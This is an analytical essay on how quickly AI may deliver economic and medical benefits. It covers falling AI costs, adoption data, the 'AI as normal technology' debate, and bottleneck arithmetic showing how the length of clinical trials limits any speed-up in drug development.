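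The cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen sharply. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *75x more capable than the best human human at AI research*, puts the fall at about tenfold a year since 2022. At that rate, a task that cost $1,000 would cost $1 three years later. Solar panels took decades to get that much cheaper. The research group Epoch AI found in 2025 that the rate varied by task, from 9-fold to 900-fold a year.

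Total spending has risen anyway, because people buy better models and use them far more. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October, at list prices. At 250 working days a year, that comes to $600,000, which is more than most researchers earn.

Prices may also be misleading, as they were for the first commercial reactors. OpenAI's adjusted operating loss in the third quarter of 2026 exceeded its revenue, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. OpenAI spends heavily on developing new models, so the loss doesn't prove that it sells each answer below cost. Many firms also compete to run models that anyone can download, so they can't easily charge much more or less than their costs. The fall in price is mostly real, but current prices may not cover the cost of developing the next model.

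More than a billion people now use AI, which reached that number much faster than other technologies did. It is less clear how deeply they use it. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, the kind that writes text and makes images, but they used it for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. Figures for companies also depend heavily on the question asked. In 2025, a US Census Bureau survey found that about one firm in ten used AI to produce goods or services, while a McKinsey survey found that 88 percent of organisations used it somewhere.

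Benefits are lagging furthest behind. Programmers are among the heaviest users of AI, and MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) reports that AI raised their coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent. Downloads didn't rise to match. Something between writing code and delivering software people want is limiting the benefits.

Scientists report a similar problem. Codreanu and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 British and American scientists, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. In a 40-hour week, that would let them do the same work about 1.2 times as fast. Altman wrote in 2025 that scientists were telling him they had become two or three times as productive. About 41 percent of those surveyed said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and 25 percent said it had shrunk. The researchers, some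 of whom work for Google, conclude that the bottleneck is moving towards testing and checking.

Drugs designed with AI are the most direct evidence about medicine. In 2024, Jayatunga and colleagues counted 24 such drugs that had finished a first-phase trial, which mainly checks safety. Of these, 21 had succeeded, a higher share than usual. In second-phase trials, which look for signs that a drug works, 4 of 10 had succeeded, about the same share as for other drugs. The numbers are small, but they suggest that AI had become good at designing safe molecules but not yet better at choosing what the molecules should do.

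One of the most advanced AI-designed drugs is rentosertib, a treatment for a fatal scarring of the lungs. Its maker, Insilico Medicine, says it went from identifying a target to choosing a molecule in about 18 months. In a trial of 71 patients published in 2025, lung capacity rose by 98 millilitres over 12 weeks at the highest dose and fell by 20 millilitres on a placebo. The result is promising, but a trial of this size can't establish that the drug saves lives. By the end of 2025, regulators had not approved any drug that AI had designed from scratch. They had, however, approved an existing arthritis drug, baricitinib, for COVID-19 after an AI system helped researchers identify it as a candidate.

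Investors are still willing to wait. Iambic, an AI drug company, had just raised $150 million on the stock market when Bell (2026) interviewed its chief executive in *Iambic CEO on taking an AI drug company public*.

### Why the record may apply to AI

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the fullest case for comparing AI with earlier technologies, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as normal technology*. They also call electricity and the internet normal, so the word doesn't mean unimportant. They distinguish between improvements in AI methods, the products that companies build with those methods, and changes in how people work. They expect the economic effects of AI to take decades even if the methods improve very quickly. The proofs of 2026 show that the methods have improved, so they don't refute this view.

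The main historical example is electricity. For nearly forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electric motors did little to raise measured productivity. Factory owners gained little by just replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. To benefit, they had to rearrange the whole factory around production lines, retrain workers and give them more freedom to make decisions, and each industry had to work out what suited it.

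AI might shorten this process by helping managers redesign their companies, which electric motors couldn't do. But Narayanan and Kapoor note that much of an organisation's knowledge is in its employees' heads. An AI system can't learn that knowledge from documents, and employees may not want to share it.

In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. Epic sold hospitals a program to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. The program was therefore partly detecting cases that doctors had already diagnosed, which doesn't help them find the ones they haven't.

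A defender of AI could plausibly argue that this was an old program with an avoidable flaw, and that better systems will find such flaws before people do. Hospitals will still want evidence from real patients before they trust a new system, because Epic's internal tests had looked good too.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that new knowledge about medicine or economic policy often requires experiments on people, which societies won't, and shouldn't, let AI developers expand rapidly. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that AI could reuse old data, simulate some experiments, and do the equivalent of millions of years of thinking to choose the best ones to run. This would help a great deal where scientists already understand the basic rules, as they do in much of chemistry. It would help less with a disease like Alzheimer's, because scientists haven't identified its cause and so can't simulate it.

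Human behaviour could limit the benefits even after a discovery. Huffington cites an estimate that how people live, including their diet and exercise, accounts for 80 percent of chronic disease and premature death. She has a commercial interest in this view because she runs a company that sells programmes for changing habits. Weight-loss drugs have also shown that medicine can sometimes succeed where advice about habits failed. But the history of cancer supports her view, because a decline in smoking prevented far more deaths than new treatments did.

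*AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that Narayanan and Kapoor move too easily from gradual effects to the conclusion that AI is like past technologies. Effects may be gradual at first and sudden later. The objection is fair, and it makes slow adoption so far weak evidence for either side. Narayanan and Kapoor are similarly cautious in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, where they discourage people from adopting their view just because one model, OpenAI's GPT-5, had disappointed them.

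### Why AI may be different

Most of the earlier technologies sped up one part of a process. Drug development, for example, kept getting more expensive for years despite faster DNA sequencing, a trend known as Eroom's law. Amodei argues that AI would be different because it could do everything a biologist does, including inventing methods and directing laboratory robots. If AI sped up every step, no step would remain at its old speed and limit the whole process.

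MacAskill and Moorhouse try to calculate how much research this would take. They use a standard model from economics:

$$\text{growth rate of technology} = \alpha \, S^{0.75} A^{-2.4}$$

Here $S$ is the amount of research effort, $A$ is the level of technology, and $\alpha$ is a constant. The power of 0.75 means doubling the number of researchers makes progress only 1.68 times as fast, because some of them duplicate each other's work. The power of minus 2.4 means ideas get harder to find as technology advances. To make progress ten times as fast, research effort would have to jump about 21.5-fold at once, then grow by 40 percent a year to offset the increasing difficulty. After ten years it would be about 620 times its original level.

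MacAskill and Moorhouse cite an estimate that the number of researchers grew about twentyfold from 1930 to 2020 while technological progress got no faster. But in their conservative scenario, AI research effort would grow ten-million-fold in the decade after it matched human effort. By their estimate, the forecast needs only about a 10,000-fold increase even if laboratories and equipment don't grow at all, so it seems to have a very large margin for error.

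The margin depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. In the version with fixed laboratories, enough extra thought can always make up for a missing experiment, while in the bottleneck formula it never can. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse try an intermediate version in which additional researchers increasingly have to wait for experiments. Ten million times the research effort then makes progress only about 13 times as fast, even before accounting for ideas getting harder to find. They admit that a century of progress in a decade is no longer clearly the result. Because this version most resembles biology, their calculation is much more convincing for mathematics and software than for medicine.

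AI research may be the most important exception to the record, because a better AI system, unlike a better nuclear reactor, can help build its successor. OpenAI's agents completed 46 percent of their two-to-four-hour tasks in October 2026, up from 23 percent in March. If these figures applied to all of the company's research, and finished tasks took no human time, research would have been 1.3 times as fast in March as without the agents, and 1.9 times as fast in October. Completing 90 percent of tasks would make it 10 times as fast, and completing 99 percent would make it 100 times as fast.

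This arithmetic weakens the argument that AI's small effects today disprove the promises. If AI gradually takes over a process, most of the speed-up comes when it takes over the last few tasks. When that will happen is hard to predict, because the remaining tasks may be the ones AI does worst, as rare situations were for driverless cars, and because some AI experiments have to wait for computer chips that factories can't produce any faster.

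AI has also beaten many recent forecasts, including those of professional forecasters and AI experts. This evidence from the past five years is more relevant to AI today than the failures of the 1960s. But most of the forecasts AI beat were about test scores and mathematics. Forecasts about its effects on jobs and services have a worse record, and radiologists are still in demand ten years after Hinton's advice to stop training them. It is reasonable to expect more surprises about what AI can do without expecting its benefits to arrive as quickly.

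Finally, software spreads faster than reactors. A company can offer a new model to hundreds of millions of people on the day it finishes testing, whereas a utility may spend a decade building one power station. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a quick release only makes a model available, and that people still need time to change their habits. After two years, generative AI had been adopted by twice the share of American adults that had adopted personal computers after three. Narayanan and Kapoor question whether this means AI has spread faster, because computers were expensive and many people who try a free chatbot hardly use it.

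Even if they are wrong about office work, fast software wouldn't make a drug reach patients sooner. Amodei considers medicine an exception to slow adoption, because patients generally get drugs once companies have developed them. That is true of many drugs, but high prices have kept the PCSK9 drugs for cholesterol and the sickle-cell treatment Casgevy from most of the people they could help.

### How much faster could drug development get?

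Suppose that a new drug takes 13 years, of which 5 go to laboratory work, 7 to human trials and 1 to the regulator's review. This is a typical total for drugs that succeed. If AI makes the laboratory work ten times as fast but trials and review still take 8 years, the bottleneck formula gives a speed-up of

$$\frac{1}{\frac{8}{13} + \frac{5}{13} \times \frac{1}{10}} \approx 1.5$$

Amodei assumes that trials and review could take about one year for a drug that works very well. With half a year in the laboratory first, the whole process would take a year and a half. That is 8.7 times as fast, close to the tenfold speed-up he promises.

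The leukaemia drug imatinib, which needed only three years of trials and review, is a middle case. If every drug could match that time, the speed-up would be 3.7-fold.

| Speed of laboratory work | Trials and review take 8 years | Trials and review take 3 years | Trials and review take 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times as fast | 1.2 | 2.4 | 3.7 |
| 10 times as fast | 1.5 | 3.7 | 8.7 |
| 100 times as fast | 1.6 | 4.3 | 12.4 |

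The result depends mostly on the assumed length of trials. If trials and review take 8 years, improving laboratory work from 10 times to 100 times as fast hardly changes the total. Cutting trials and review to 1 year makes the whole process almost six times faster. People who argue about how intelligent AI will become are therefore mostly arguing about laboratory speed, which matters less, unless greater intelligence also shortens trials.

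Failures make the length of trials matter even more. Suppose researchers need three attempts to cure a disease and must learn from each before starting the next. With laboratory work ten times as fast, the three attempts would take 25.5 years if trials and review take 8 years each time, 10.5 years at imatinib's pace, and 4.5 years on Amodei's assumption, the only case that meets a ten-year deadline.

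Testing many drugs at once would help if they failed for different reasons. If ten drugs each had an independent 10 percent chance of success, there would be a 65 percent chance that at least one would succeed. But drugs based on the same mistaken theory tend to fail together. Companies spent decades testing Alzheimer's drugs aimed at amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains, and nearly all of the drugs failed.

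Could trials really take a year? Amodei is right that better drugs need smaller trials. Statisticians estimate the number of cases of a disease that a prevention trial has to observe as roughly

$$\text{cases needed} = \frac{31.4}{(\ln r)^2}$$

where $r$ is the risk of falling ill with the drug divided by the risk without it. This gives a trial an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect at the usual standard of evidence. If a drug prevents 20 percent of cases, $r$ is 0.8 and the trial needs about 630 cases. If it prevents half, the trial needs only about 65. Suppose that 2 percent of untreated volunteers develop Alzheimer's each year. A one-year trial would then need about 35,000 volunteers for the weaker drug, but only about 4,400 for the stronger one.

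Alzheimer's starts damaging the brain up to twenty years before symptoms appear. If a drug works only at that early stage, researchers can't show within a year that it prevents symptoms, even if it works perfectly. They would need a substitute measure, such as a blood test that reliably predicts who will fall ill. Amodei makes a similar point about ageing, where he thinks reliable measures might be the most important thing researchers lack.

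A substitute measure can mislead, however, and checking one requires following patients for years. In 2021 the FDA approved the drug aducanumab because it removed amyloid from the brain, although its trials hadn't clearly shown that it helped patients. Its maker abandoned it in 2024.
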